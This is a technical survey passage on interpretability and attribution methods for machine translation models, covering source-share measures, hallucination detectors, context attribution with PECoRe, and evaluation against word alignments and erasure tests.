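ALTI-Logit, a successor to ALTI+ for language models, explains individual output words. According to Arras and colleagues, it divides the chosen word's logit among the attention and feed-forward layers that added to the final vector, then uses the ALTI tables to trace the attention layers' share back to the input tokens. The feed-forward layers' share is not traced back, so the input tokens' scores account for only part of the logit.

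Arras and colleagues compared ALTI-Logit with relevance propagation and gradients on English sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. They explained the difference in logits between the singular and the plural form, and looked up where the subject ranked among all the tokens. A sentence counts as 1 if the subject ranks first, ½ if it ranks second, ⅓ if it ranks third, and so on. The averages were:

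| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.326 |
| Gradient × input | 0.316 | 0.353 | 0.407 |
| Gradient norm | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.366 |
| Relevance, attention held constant | 0.637 | 0.706 | 0.533 |
| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.634 | 0.814 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 0.808 | 0.623 |

Using the model's internals clearly helped on GPT-2 and Llama, where gradient × input performed close to random, but on BERT a simple gradient norm did as well as AttnLRP. ALTI-Logit was the best method on GPT-2 and AttnLRP was the best on Llama, including on the larger versions of both models. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the best method differed between such similar architectures. Until someone can, a good result on one model family is weak evidence that a method will work well on a translation model from another.

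## Source sentence, translation so far and earlier sentences

A map with rows only for source words leaves out part of the input. The translation so far can matter more than the source, as when the model predicts "gentlemen" after "ladies and". Systems that translate documents may also read earlier sentences, which often show what a pronoun refers to. A language model's prompt may also contain sample translations.

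The backward pass can compute gradients for the prefix as easily as for the source. Measuring the source's total contribution to a decision is harder. Researchers want to measure it mainly because of hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little or nothing to do with the source.

### Why gradient sizes are not shares

Gradient norms depend on the scale of the embeddings, so they don't reliably measure how much the source sentence and the prefix each contributed to an output word. Suppose the norms for an output word add up to 0.6 over the source tokens and 0.4 over the prefix tokens, giving the source an apparent share of 60%. If the two languages have separate embedding tables, an engineer could double every source embedding and adjust the first encoder layer so that the model's output stays the same for every sentence. The source gradients would then be half as large, and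 the source's apparent share would fall to 0.3 out of 0.7, or 43%.

Gradient × input avoids this problem because the doubled embedding makes up for the halved gradient. However, its scores can be negative. If the source words total 0.5 and the prefix words −0.4, the sum is 0.1 and the source's "share" is 500%. Integrated gradients along a path that changes both source and prefix would have a known total, but their scores could also be negative, so shares could still exceed 100%.

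ALTI+ scores and the relevance scores of Voita and colleagues do yield shares, because they are never negative and have a fixed total. The source share is the sum of the source words' scores divided by that total. Relevance propagation divides up a logit, while ALTI+ divides up the decoder's final vector, so the two methods' source shares can differ for the same prediction.

### Gradients for the prefix

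Ferrando and Costa-jussà extended SmoothGrad to the prefix. They add noise to the prefix embeddings, leave the source alone, and score prefix token $i$ for output token $y_t$ by

$$\psi(y_i, y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big\lVert \nabla_{y_i} P(y_t \mid \hat y^{\,n}_{<t}, x) \big\rVert$$

where $\hat y^{\,n}_{<t}$ is the $n$-th noisy copy of the prefix and $x$ is the source. The standard deviation of the noise is 1% of each embedding's length. In 512 dimensions, this makes the noise vector about 23% as long as the embedding, whatever the embedding's scale. The formula takes the norm before averaging, so opposing gradients do not cancel.

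For the source and the prefix as wholes, they instead add noise to one, keep the other fixed, and compute the variance of the output token's probability. The variance isn't a share either. If noise in the prefix moves the probability ten times as far as noise in the source, the prefix's variance is a hundred times as large.

The method gave sensible results for the example sentence, which thanks a Mr Burtone for his report. The model predicted "bur", the first piece of the name, almost entirely from the source. For the next piece, "t", it still relied heavily on the source, but "bur" also had a high score. It predicted "by" mainly from the translation so far, where "begin" scored highest. "Thanking" had a strong influence on "for".

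These are also the kinds of words that cross-attention links badly. In the layer with the best links, 60.6% of the errors connected a word to the end marker or the final punctuation mark. Among prepositions and similar words, 49.1% had more than half of their attention on those two tokens, compared with 24% of nouns, 12.4% of verbs and 6.8% of numbers. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà ignored the attention to the two tokens, the alignment error rate fell from 47.7 to 39.3, so some of the model's attention had still been on the right source words.

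On this basis, they claim that attention fails to align words but largely explains predictions, since the weight on the nearly empty token controls how much the decoder takes from the source. Their evidence from gradients and noise comes mostly from one sentence. Ferrando and colleagues later checked the link on 1,000 test sentences and found that attention to the end marker correlates strongly with the prefix's contribution in almost every layer. Part of this correlation is automatic because the weights add up to one, so attention to an empty vector leaves less for the other source tokens. The gradients also showed that "begin" had helped to produce "by", which cross-attention cannot show.

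### How the source share changes

Voita and colleagues trained English-French Transformers on 1 to 30 million sentence pairs. They averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs that all had the same lengths, such as 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens, to compare positions across sentences.

The source share is 1 by definition at the first step, because there is no prefix yet. It then falls as the translation grows, and drops sharply at the end marker. Voita and colleagues suggest that a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words come next, while the model has to attend more to what it has already written to stay fluent. The share may also fall simply because the number of prefix tokens grows while the number of source tokens stays the same.

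They also measured the entropy of the source scores, which is low when a few words receive most of the relevance. The entropy rises over the first two thirds of the translation and then falls, but it is very high for the last punctuation mark and the end marker, apparently because ending a sentence takes information from all over the source.

Voita and colleagues found that the source's end marker contributes much more than any other source token, which fits poorly with the work on attention. ALTI+ assigns the marker almost no contribution because the marker's value vector is close to zero. The two studies used different language pairs, and the methods treat attention differently. There is little reason to trust scores for the end marker until someone runs both methods on the same model.

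#### More data and longer training

Models trained on more data relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer source words. During training of the model with 1 million pairs, the source share first fell while the scores became more concentrated, and then both trends reversed. In a long final stage, the source share fell again, but very little changed. After about 20,000 training batches, the model already relied on nearly the same tokens as at the end.

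#### Random prefixes

Voita and colleagues also replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated sentence in the target language. The source share dropped at every position, even where the prefix was only one random token. The relevance still assigned to the source was spread widely over its words. They conclude that the model easily enters a hallucination mode, in which it continues the prefix and makes little use of the source.

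This doesn't show how often the same thing happens in normal use, because a fluent continuation of an unrelated sentence has to draw on that sentence. When the model had written the prefix itself, the source share was higher than with human translations, perhaps because the model's wording is simpler.

The experiment is more useful for comparing training methods. In ordinary training, a model only sees correct human prefixes, but in use it has to continue its own, which may contain mistakes. Minimum risk training avoids this mismatch, called exposure bias, by having the model produce candidate translations and penalising those that differ from the human one. Of the models that Voita and colleagues compared, the one trained this way kept the highest source share when given random prefixes. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the share, while doing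 the same to the source words lowered it. Both results are consistent with models learning to rely less on an input that is often wrong.

#### Many languages in one model

Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI+ to M2M, which translates between 100 languages. The source share was much lower for translation from English into Zulu or Xhosa, which have little training data, than in the opposite direction. Translation between English and French or Spanish showed no such gap. They suggest that the model treats a Zulu or Xhosa prefix somewhat like a corrupted one and relies less on the source. This would agree with the finding that more training data raises the source share.

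Tokenization may also affect the source share. The later pieces of a word depend partly on the earlier pieces, as with "Burtone", so a language whose words split into many pieces would have a lower source share even in good translations. Comparing source shares between languages is therefore risky.

M2M also reads a tag that names the language. The tag contributed about equally to most output words, but less to names like "Mr. Williams" and borrowed words like "hobby". Ferrando and colleagues think the model needs the tag less for words that occur in many languages.

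### Detecting hallucinations

Hallucinations should have a low source share if they are detached from the source. Ferrando and colleagues tested this by inserting a placeholder for unknown words into the prefix. They counted a hallucination when the BLEU score was at least 20 without the placeholder and at most 3 with it. The source share was far lower in these cases.

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested the idea on hallucinations that a German-English Transformer had produced without such interference. For each output token they added up the ALTI+ scores of all source tokens, then averaged these sums over the output. They preferred ALTI+ to relevance propagation because it takes less computation. Professional annotators had labelled the 3,415 translations in their data, 323 of them as hallucinations.

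They compared the source share with several other detectors. The simplest uses the average log-probability of the output tokens, on the theory that a model is less confident when it hallucinates. COMET-QE estimates translation quality without a human reference. LaBSE is a separate model that turns sentences in different languages into vectors, so that the distance between source and translation reflects how much their meanings differ. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC, where 50 is chance) and the precision when a detector catches 90% of the hallucinations, meaning the percentage of its alarms that are correct:

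| Detector | All: AUC | All: precision | Fully detached: AUC | Fully detached: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |
| Log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |

The source share works very well for fully detached translations, where nothing in the output corresponds to the source. It has more than twice the precision of log-probability and nearly matches LaBSE, without using a second model. It is much weaker for hallucinations in general. To catch 90% of them, a user would have to check about 2,300 of the 3,415 translations, and only 12.5% of those checked would be hallucinations, barely better than the 9.5% expected from picking at random. Dale and colleagues point out that averaging over the whole output hides hallucinations that affect only part of it.

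Precision would also be lower in practice, because hallucinations are far more common in the collection than in ordinary output. Its compilers used ten methods to pick out suspicious translations from 1.8 million.

Dale and colleagues then used the source share to repair translations. They generated ten alternatives for each sentence by randomly switching off parts of the model, and kept the one with the highest share. They tested this on 200 sentences, chosen so that more than half of the original translations were hallucinations. The method cut the number of hallucinations by more than half. Human judges rated 49% of the new translations as correct, compared with 20% of the originals. Using COMET-QE to choose the translation instead gave 54%, and using LaBSE gave 56%.

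#### Results for more languages

These results come from one model and one language pair. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *HalOmi*, collected human labels for 18 translation directions, all translated by the multilingual model NLLB-200. They also produced artificial hallucinations by reducing the output of the model's cross-attention to 30%. The scores are averages over the directions and give the share of translation pairs that a detector ranks in the right order, with 0.5 as chance:

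| Detector | Natural hallucinations | Artificial hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Source share (ALTI+) | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Unusual attention pattern | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On natural hallucinations, the source share does worse than log-probability, which requires no attribution. It does better only on artificial ones, as expected, because weakening cross-attention directly reduces the source's contribution. The low source share in the earlier experiments with random prefixes and inserted placeholders may likewise be a direct result of how those experiments disrupted the model.

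Two translations into Spanish show that the average can fail to reveal an error. NLLB-200 correctly translated ":::Jeez." as "Dios mío", with a source share of 0.58. It translated "Bye," as "Hasta luego, amigo", adding the word "friend", with the same source share. The share was lower, at 0.23, when the input was only a date and time and the model produced a sentence about a social security bill.

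ALTI+ scores identified hallucinated output words better than log-probability did, and combining the two was better still. However, the source share also tends to be low at the end of a correctly translated word, where the earlier pieces largely determine the last one.

The total source contribution may also be the wrong quantity to examine. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) proposes the alternative hypothesis that during a hallucination, the distribution of contributions over the source words hardly changes from one output step to the next. Normally one would expect it to change, since different output words translate different source words. A model that keeps relying on the same few source words could have a high source share and still hallucinate.

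### Earlier sentences

Without context, a translator cannot know whether English "they" should be "ils" or "elles" in French. An attribution method for document translation has to find the output words that depend on earlier sentences, and then the words in those sentences that influenced them. Researchers had usually studied these problems separately. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues combined them in a method called PECoRe in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023).

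In their example, a model translates a question as "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?", with a feminine "they") when it can see the context, and as "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" when it cannot. The procedure is:

1. Translate the sentence with its context.
2. Remove the context and feed the same translation to the model by force decoding. At every token, compare the model's probabilities with and without the context.
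3. Mark a token as context-sensitive if the difference is unusually large, for example more than one standard deviation above the average for the sentence. Here this should pick out "elles".
4. For each marked token, compute the gradient of a contrastive score at the embeddings of the context words, and take its norm.
5. Keep the context words whose norms are unusually large, and pair them with the marked token.

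The best measure for the comparison was the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which takes all possible next tokens into account:

$$D = \sum_v P_{\text{ctx}}(v)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}$$

If "elles" has a probability of 0.7 with context and 0.1 without, and "ils" has the remaining probability in each case, the divergence is 1.03. If the context doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is zero.

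Sarti and colleagues tried two contrastive scores in the gradient step. One is the probability with context minus the probability without it. Despite the subtraction, this is an ordinary gradient. The second probability does not depend on the context words, so its derivative at their embeddings is zero. The other score is the divergence itself, with the gradient

$$\nabla D = \sum_v \nabla P_{\text{ctx}}(v)\, \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(v)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(v)}$$

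Here the comparison matters because tokens have positive weights if the context made them more likely and negative weights if it made them less likely. With only two candidates, such as "elles" and "ils", both scores still rank the context words in the same order, because one probability rises by as much as the other falls.

#### Tests of PECoRe

Sarti and colleagues tested the method on 650 English-French examples in which people had marked the ambiguous words and the clues in the context. They first fine-tuned three translation models to use up to four preceding sentences. The larger of two OpusMT models then chose the right pronoun in 83% of the examples from one set of film and television subtitles. The context was necessary in only 58% of the examples. In another 25%, the model was right without it, often because it defaults to the masculine. Pointing to the human-marked clue in those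 cases would give a plausible explanation, but probably not the real reason for the model's choice.

They also tried to identify context-sensitive words by the context's share of the total gradient norm, but this worked poorly. Even a perfectly measured share would not reliably identify these words, because a word can draw heavily on earlier sentences and still be the same without them, and a small contribution can tip a close decision between two pronouns.

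The two gradient scores were the most robust at finding the clues across the test sets, though results varied widely from sentence to sentence. The best single attention head, which Sarti and colleagues chose using the answers, lost the most accuracy when PECoRe had to find the ambiguous words itself. These comparisons with human markings measure plausibility. The part of PECoRe that identifies context-sensitive words has a stronger claim to faithfulness, because it removes the context and observes the change.

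PECoRe also found errors that nobody was looking for. In an article about the French Revolution, the model used the feminine pronoun "elles" for the king and Madame Elizabeth, which PECoRe traced to the phrase "mob of market women" in the previous sentence. In a sports report, another model translated the score "26-00" as "26:00", which PECoRe traced to the kick-off time "10:00" in the previous sentence.

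### What language models take from the prompt

Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, applied ALTI to Llama-2 7B, a general language model, and to two versions of Tower, which is Llama-2 trained further for translation. The models translated German and Russian to and from English. Each prompt contained five sample translations in shuffled order, followed by the sentence to translate. Zaranis and colleagues summed the token scores in each part of the input and averaged the totals over the output.

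The source side of each sample contributed more than its translation, and earlier samples contributed more than later ones. In the models not trained on sentence pairs, the first sample contributed the most in over 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if position made no difference.

Part of this pattern may come from the method. In a language model, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the first tokens have more paths to the output. Suppose a model has three tokens and two layers, and every position draws equally on all those it can see. Multiplying the tables of the two layers, as ALTI does, gives the first token 0.61 of the last vector, the second 0.28 and the third 0.11, so the scores fall from left to right even though no position gives extra weight to earlier tokens in either layer.

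Zaranis and colleagues have some evidence that position is not the only cause. When they put an instruction to translate at the beginning of the prompt, it contributed very little. But each part's score is a sum over its tokens, so the instruction's shortness could also explain its low score. In a better test, they made the last sample a copy of the sentence to translate, together with its translation. This greatly weakened the advantage of the early samples, especially in the Tower models, so the scores depend partly on content. In the models not trained on sentence pairs, the first sample still scored highest far more often than chance would predict.

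Comparisons between models are safer, because the same mask applies to all of them. The samples contributed much less in Tower than in Llama-2. A version of Tower trained on the same amount of text, but without sentence pairs, behaved more like Llama-2. Training on sentence pairs therefore seems to make a model rely less on the samples, perhaps because it no longer needs them to identify the task.

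Low source contributions also sometimes revealed errors here. In one case, Tower ignored the sentence it was supposed to translate and copied the translation from the first sample word for word. The sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as the source side of the first sample. An encoder-decoder model that makes little use of the source can draw only on its own prefix, but a language model can also draw on other parts of the prompt. Attribution for language models therefore has to cover every part of the prompt separately, not just the source and the prefix.

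## Testing attributions against word alignments

Word alignment links each word of a sentence to the words that translate it. Statistical translation systems, which came before neural ones, relied on these links. Researchers test alignment software on a few hundred sentence pairs that people have linked by hand, and these pairs can also test attribution maps. If the highest score for "yesterday" falls on "Gestern", the map matches the annotators' link.

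### From scores to links

The usual method links each output word to the source word with the highest score. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, write this as

$$A_{t,j} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = \arg\max_{j'} S_{t,j'} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $S_{t,j}$ is the score of source word $j$ for output word $t$. In the invented map for "Anna arrived yesterday", this links "Anna" to "Anna", "arrived" to "kam" and "yesterday" to "Gestern". The German "an" gets no link, because "arrived" can have only one and "kam" has the higher score (0.50 against 0.35). The method also links every output word to something, even a word with no counterpart in the source. And it ignores how clear the winner was, so 0.50 against 0.35 counts the same as 0.85 against 0.05.

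*OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links two words if the method has linked any token of one to any token of the other.

A second model that translates from English into German can supply missing links. Each German output word gets one English word, so both "kam" and "an" can link to "arrived". The researcher then merges the two sets of links. The intersection keeps only the links that both directions share, three in this case, and the union keeps all four. A common compromise, grow-diag, starts from the intersection. It then adds a link found in only one direction if it is next to an existing link in the table and connects a word that has none yet. Here it would add "an"–"arrived", which is diagonally next to "Anna"–"Anna".

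Merging usually improves the links, but the merged links depend on two translation models, so their error rate doesn't measure how well a map explains either model.

### Alignment error rate

According to *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial, the standard measure is the alignment error rate (AER). It allows for annotators who mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. Let $A$ be the predicted links, $S$ the sure links and $P$ the possible links, which include the sure ones. Then

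$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

Suppose the annotators marked "Gestern"–"yesterday", "Anna"–"Anna" and "kam"–"arrived" as sure and "an"–"arrived" as possible. A method finds the first two and "an"–"arrived", misses "kam"–"arrived", and wrongly links "an" to "yesterday". It predicted four links, of which two are sure and three are either sure or possible, so its AER is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.29. Papers usually report AER as a percentage, which here is 29.

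A method can include or omit a link that is only possible without being penalized. In the example, the method's precision, the share of its links that are at least possible, is 3/4, and its recall, the share of the sure links that it found, is 2/3. *Generative latent neural models for automatic word alignment* (2020) points out that the Romanian-English test data contain only sure links. For such data, AER is one minus the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Because annotation practices differ in this way, an AER of 30 for one language pair may be as good as an AER of 15 for another.

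The merging method also affects the score. *Is Prosody Lost in Translation?* (2026) gives results for fast-align, a statistical alignment tool, on 508 German-English sentence pairs. The intersection had a precision of 82.2% and a recall of 47.6%, and the union had 56.3% and 62.6%. Grow-diag had the lowest AER, 37.4, compared with 39.6 for the intersection and 40.8 for the union. (Other tests of fast-align on these sentences report an AER about ten points lower, so only the comparison between merging methods is likely to carry over.)

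### Three architectures and three language pairs

Ding and colleagues tested their gradient maps against word alignments made by hand. They trained LSTM models, convolutional models (which combine neighbouring words through a sliding window) and Transformers, in both directions for each language pair. They used 1.9 million sentence pairs to train the German-English models, 1.1 million for French-English and 0.4 million for Romanian-English. The hand-aligned test sets had 508, 447 and 248 sentence pairs, respectively.

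With force decoding, the AER for German to English was:

| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5 | 42.8 | 53.4 |
| Gradient × input | 33.1 | 47.5 | 77.7 |
| Gradient × input with SmoothGrad | 27.3 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 39.0 | 41.0 | 51.1 |
| Mean absolute gradient with SmoothGrad | 40.7 | 39.4 | 36.4 |

Plain gradient × input beat attention only in the convolutional model, and it was far worse in the Transformer. Averaging it over noisy copies of the input cut the Transformer's error rate from 77.7 to 36.4. When Ding and colleagues averaged the attention weights in the same way, the error rate rose in all three models, so noise alone does not explain the improvement.

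They attribute the weaker results of the mean absolute gradient to its missing sign. The convolutional and LSTM results fit this explanation, but the Transformer results don't. With SmoothGrad, the signed and unsigned scores tied for German to English. The unsigned score did better in three of the other five directions, including English to French (27.0 against 29.7), although the signed score was slightly ahead on all three language pairs after merging. For a Transformer, the averaging matters more than the sign.

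Two statistical tools provide a point of comparison. Fast-align and the older GIZA++ learn from sentence pairs which words tend to translate each other. The table shows the AER after merging both directions, with SmoothGrad and gradient × input for the translation models:

| | German-English | French-English | Romanian-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 22.3 | 8.5 | 27.2 |
| LSTM | 23.7 | 13.8 | 32.0 |
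| Transformer | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| fast-align | 27.0 | 10.5 | 32.1 |
| GIZA++ | 21.4 | 5.9 | 27.9 |

The convolutional model beat fast-align on every language pair and narrowly beat GIZA++ on Romanian-English, the pair with the least training data. Ding and colleagues conclude that some translation models learn good word links without being trained to. The comparison somewhat favours the tools, because they usually learn from the complete sentence pairs they have to link. When Ding and colleagues trained fast-align first and then applied it to the test sentences, its error rates rose to 30.0, 13.6 and 35.9, and the Transformer then beat it on German-English and Romanian-English.

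Ding and colleagues had no separate hand-linked data, so they tuned SmoothGrad on 30 sentences from the German-English test set. They left those sentences in the test set and marked the affected scores. With so few sentences, this probably made little difference to the scores. However, they chose the noise level to match human links, and a closer match is not evidence that the resulting maps are more faithful.

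### Letting the model choose its words

Because force decoding can make a model produce words to which it assigns low probability, Ding and colleagues repeated the test with free decoding. To get reference links, they ran an automatic alignment tool in both directions. They counted links found in both directions as sure and the rest as possible.

For German to English, gradient × input with SmoothGrad now had an AER of 13.7 for the convolutional model, 20.5 for the LSTM and 26.6 for the Transformer, compared with 27.4, 33.6 and 50.2 for attention. The Transformer's plain gradient × input map was still poor, at 76.7. Its smoothed unsigned gradient was again close to the signed one, at 27.8.

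The lower error rates do not show that free decoding gives more accurate attributions. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model's attributions are less noisy when it is confident in its output, but they also found that the models translated more literally than people do, which makes the words easier to link. Their entropy measurements support the second explanation. The entropy of the smoothed scores, which measures how widely they spread over the source words, was only slightly lower with free decoding than with force decoding (2.74 versus 2.76 for the Transformer, and 1.79 versus 1.89 for the convolutional model).

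The reference links are also less reliable. Ding and colleagues mention fast-align as a source of noise in these links, and it had an AER of 27.0 against human links for German-English. A method that finds a correct link can lose points if fast-align missed it, and a method that makes the same mistakes as fast-align will gain points. The results are still a useful check, because the methods rank in much the same order as with force decoding.

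### Other methods on the same sentences

Several later studies used the same 508 German-English sentence pairs, force decoding and a similar six-layer Transformer, so their results are roughly comparable. The next table gives the AER without merging. The first column uses scores from the step where the model predicts the output word. The second uses attention from the next step, when that word is an input to the decoder.

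| Method | At prediction | One step later |
|---|---|---|
| Attention (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Attention without the final tokens | 39.3 | 23.5 |
| The same, with heads weighted by gradients | 38.5 | 22.1 |
| Vector norms | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| ALTI+, contributions in one layer | 38.8 | not tested |
| Attention (Chen and colleagues) | 33.3 | 20.9 |
| Masking each source token | 38.1 | not tested |
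| Gradient × input with SmoothGrad | 36.4 | not tested |

The vector norms come from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They measure the length of each source position's weighted vector, so emptied tokens get low scores. ALTI+ had the best result, 38.8, of the four methods that Ferrando and colleagues compared. But they tested only the contributions of the encoder's vectors in the fifth decoder layer, not the complete map that traces those vectors back to the source words. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the maps that ALTI+ users normally see match word alignments.

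Ferrando and Costa-jussà used gradients to improve attention. For each head, they added up the gradient norms at its value vectors and gave heads with larger sums more weight in the average. At the prediction step, this alone barely changed the error rate (47.6 instead of 47.7). One step later, it lowered the error rate from 29.8 to 27.1, because the early layers, which give the best alignment links there, have more specialised heads.

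SmoothGrad did slightly better than ALTI+, but the difference is too small to settle which is better. The ALTI+ score is an average over five training runs with a standard deviation of 1.3, and Ding and colleagues report no standard deviation for SmoothGrad.

The attention scores are a bigger problem for the 2019 comparison. Ding and colleagues took the Transformer's attention from the last layer, which gave them 53.4. Chen and colleagues report 33.3 using the second-to-last layer, which beats SmoothGrad in five of the six directions across the three language pairs, including this one. Part of SmoothGrad's lead over attention may therefore come from a poor choice of layer. However, the second-to-last layer also had an advantage, because earlier researchers selected it by comparing all the layers on the test set.

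Even this correction is uncertain. Ferrando and Costa-jussà also read the second-to-last layer, using the same standard model configuration and the same sentences, and got 47.7. This 14-point gap between two versions of one method is larger than most gaps between different methods in the table, so differences of a few points between papers are not a reason to prefer one method over another.

### How dedicated aligners compare today

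Current alignment software does much better than any of these methods. *BinaryAlign* (Lopez Latouche, Carbonneau and Swanson, 2024) uses a multilingual language model that reads both sentences together. One source word is marked, and the model classifies each target word separately as corresponding to it or not, so a word can have several links or none. When trained on hand-linked data for other languages but none for German-English, the system had an AER of 11.6. With 300 hand-linked German-English sentence pairs for training, it had an AER of 7.7 on the remaining 208.

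OmniAlign compares the vectors of the source and target tokens and uses a single model for all languages. It had an AER of 11.0 on the same 208 pairs. It handles long texts better than BinaryAlign. When Yang and colleagues joined five Chinese-English sentence pairs into one, BinaryAlign's error rate rose from 4.8 to 22.8, while OmniAlign's rose only from 8.5 to 8.6.

For comparison, the best merged gradient result on German-English was 22.3. A dedicated aligner is therefore the better choice for someone who only needs word links, for example to transfer formatting from a text to its translation. Attribution can produce links while the translation is still being generated, but its main purpose is to explain the model, which a dedicated aligner cannot do.

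### Why good word links may be bad explanations

Source words are often useful for predicting an output word that does not translate them. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), the paper that introduced attention to machine translation, gives the example of "the man", translated as "l'homme". Annotators would link "l'" to "the". But the form of the French article depends on the noun that follows, so the model has to use "man" to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". If "man" has the highest attribution score for "l'", the attribution may be a correct explanation, but the alignment test will still count it as an error.

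*What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) attributes the differences between attention and word alignment to such context words. It also reports that closer agreement with alignments does not always help a model predict the next word. Ding and colleagues report that training attention to match alignments occasionally made the model lose important information.

The prefix causes a similar problem. The test requires a source word for "gentlemen", even though the model predicted it largely from "ladies" in its own translation. A method that correctly gives low scores to all the source words must still link "gentlemen" to one of them, so whether the link is right depends on small differences between low scores.

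Some word alignments are also inherently unclear. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) includes a German-English example in which both attention and fast-align give blurry results for "have been" and the German "sind" ("are"). Neither English word alone obviously corresponds to "sind".

A method can produce accurate word alignments without explaining the model's predictions well. Attention had its lowest error rates one step after the prediction, too late for those weights to have influenced the choice of word. Masking each source token directly measures how the prediction changes, but it scored worse than SmoothGrad. Fast-align is an even clearer example because it does not use the translation model. For a given human translation, it would produce the same links whichever model was being explained. Yet its unmerged AER of 28.4 is lower than any result for the Transformer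 in the "At prediction" column.

AER therefore measures plausibility. Ding and colleagues say that researchers may want to avoid word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods because it is ambiguous. They could not tell whether an error meant the model had not learned the link, the gradient method had failed to recover it, or the link was debatable. They recommend simpler tasks with clear answers, such as subject-verb agreement, which Ding and Koehn later used for language models.

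A very high error rate can still be a useful warning. Names, numbers and many nouns have an obvious counterpart in the source, and a translation model could hardly produce them without it. If a map regularly gives the highest score for "Anna" to some other word, the cause is more likely noise than a hidden strategy of the model. The plain gradient's error rate of 77.7 for the Transformer is high enough to suggest noise, but the difference between 36.4 and 38.8 cannot show which of two methods is more faithful.

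## Testing attributions by erasing words and training student models

In an erasure test, researchers remove the source words that an attribution method ranks highest and measure how much worse the model's translation becomes. Unlike hand-made word links, which are the same for every model, the result depends on the model being tested. Other tests use attributions to help a second model predict the translation. The two approaches give conflicting results on whether gradients or attention weights better identify the words that matter.

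### Removing the top-ranked words

He et al. trained Transformers on 20.6 million Chinese-English, 35.5 million English-French and 1.9 million English-Japanese sentence pairs. They ranked the words of each test sentence by importance, the sum of a word's integrated gradients over the whole translation, and removed the top words in three ways. Deletion turns "Gestern kam Anna an" into "kam Anna an". Masking keeps the word's place but sets its embedding to zero. Grammatical replacement inserts another word of the same part of speech, as in "Oft kam Anna an" ("Anna often arrived"), so the new sentence is still grammatical but may be nonsense.

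For comparison, they also removed random words, random content words, frequent words (ignoring the 50 most frequent) and the words with the most attention. They measured a source word's attention by its largest last-layer attention weight at any output step.

Removing the five words chosen by integrated gradients from each Chinese sentence lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than removing random words, and by about 1 point more than removing the words chosen by attention. Integrated gradients caused the largest drop with all three kinds of removal. Removing content words or frequent words did only slightly more damage than removing random ones, so part of speech and frequency are poor guides to which words the model needs.

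Integrated gradients also ranked first with a recurrent model and in the other five translation directions, although these tests used only masking. Masking the top five words cut the BLEU score for Chinese-to-English translation by 55% in the Transformer and by 64% in the recurrent model.

The lead over attention is less secure than the lead over random words. The alignment tests suggest that the last layer of a Transformer is a poor choice for extracting attention, so a lead of one BLEU point over last-layer attention might disappear if attention were taken from a better layer.

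BLEU also compares the new translation with a human one rather than with the model's original output. If the model had already mistranslated "Gestern", removing it might not lower the score, even if the word had strongly influenced the original output. These tests therefore identify the words needed for a good translation, which are not always the words that influenced the model's own translation.

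#### What the important words have in common

He and colleagues used a regression model to find which of a word's properties are associated with high importance. Part of speech and the number of target words linked to a source word together contributed over 95%. The word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree contributed less than 4%.

Chinese source words linked to two or more target words made up 8.7% of the source words but received 14.6% of the importance. This is partly because the score is summed over output words. Giving these words more importance also helps in the erasure test, since erasing one can damage several words of the translation.

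The important parts of speech differed between language pairs. Nouns received more importance than their share of the words in Chinese-English translation, as did prepositions in English-French. In English-Japanese, punctuation marks made up 9.6% of the words but received 12.0% of the importance. He et al. suggest that punctuation shows which words belong together, which may help the model with the large changes in word order that Japanese requires.

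### Erasing one word at a time

Integrated gradients estimates each word's effect, which researchers can also test directly by erasing the word. To do this, He and colleagues masked each source word in turn, translated the sentence again, and ranked the words by how much the BLEU score fell. Unlike integrated gradients, this method requires a human translation.

Masking only the top-ranked word did more damage when the ranking came from direct erasure. This is expected, because direct erasure ranks words by how much damage masking them does. With two or more words masked, the integrated gradients ranking did more damage. Direct erasure masks one word at a time, so it can miss words that supply the same information, as in the "zwei Katzen" example.

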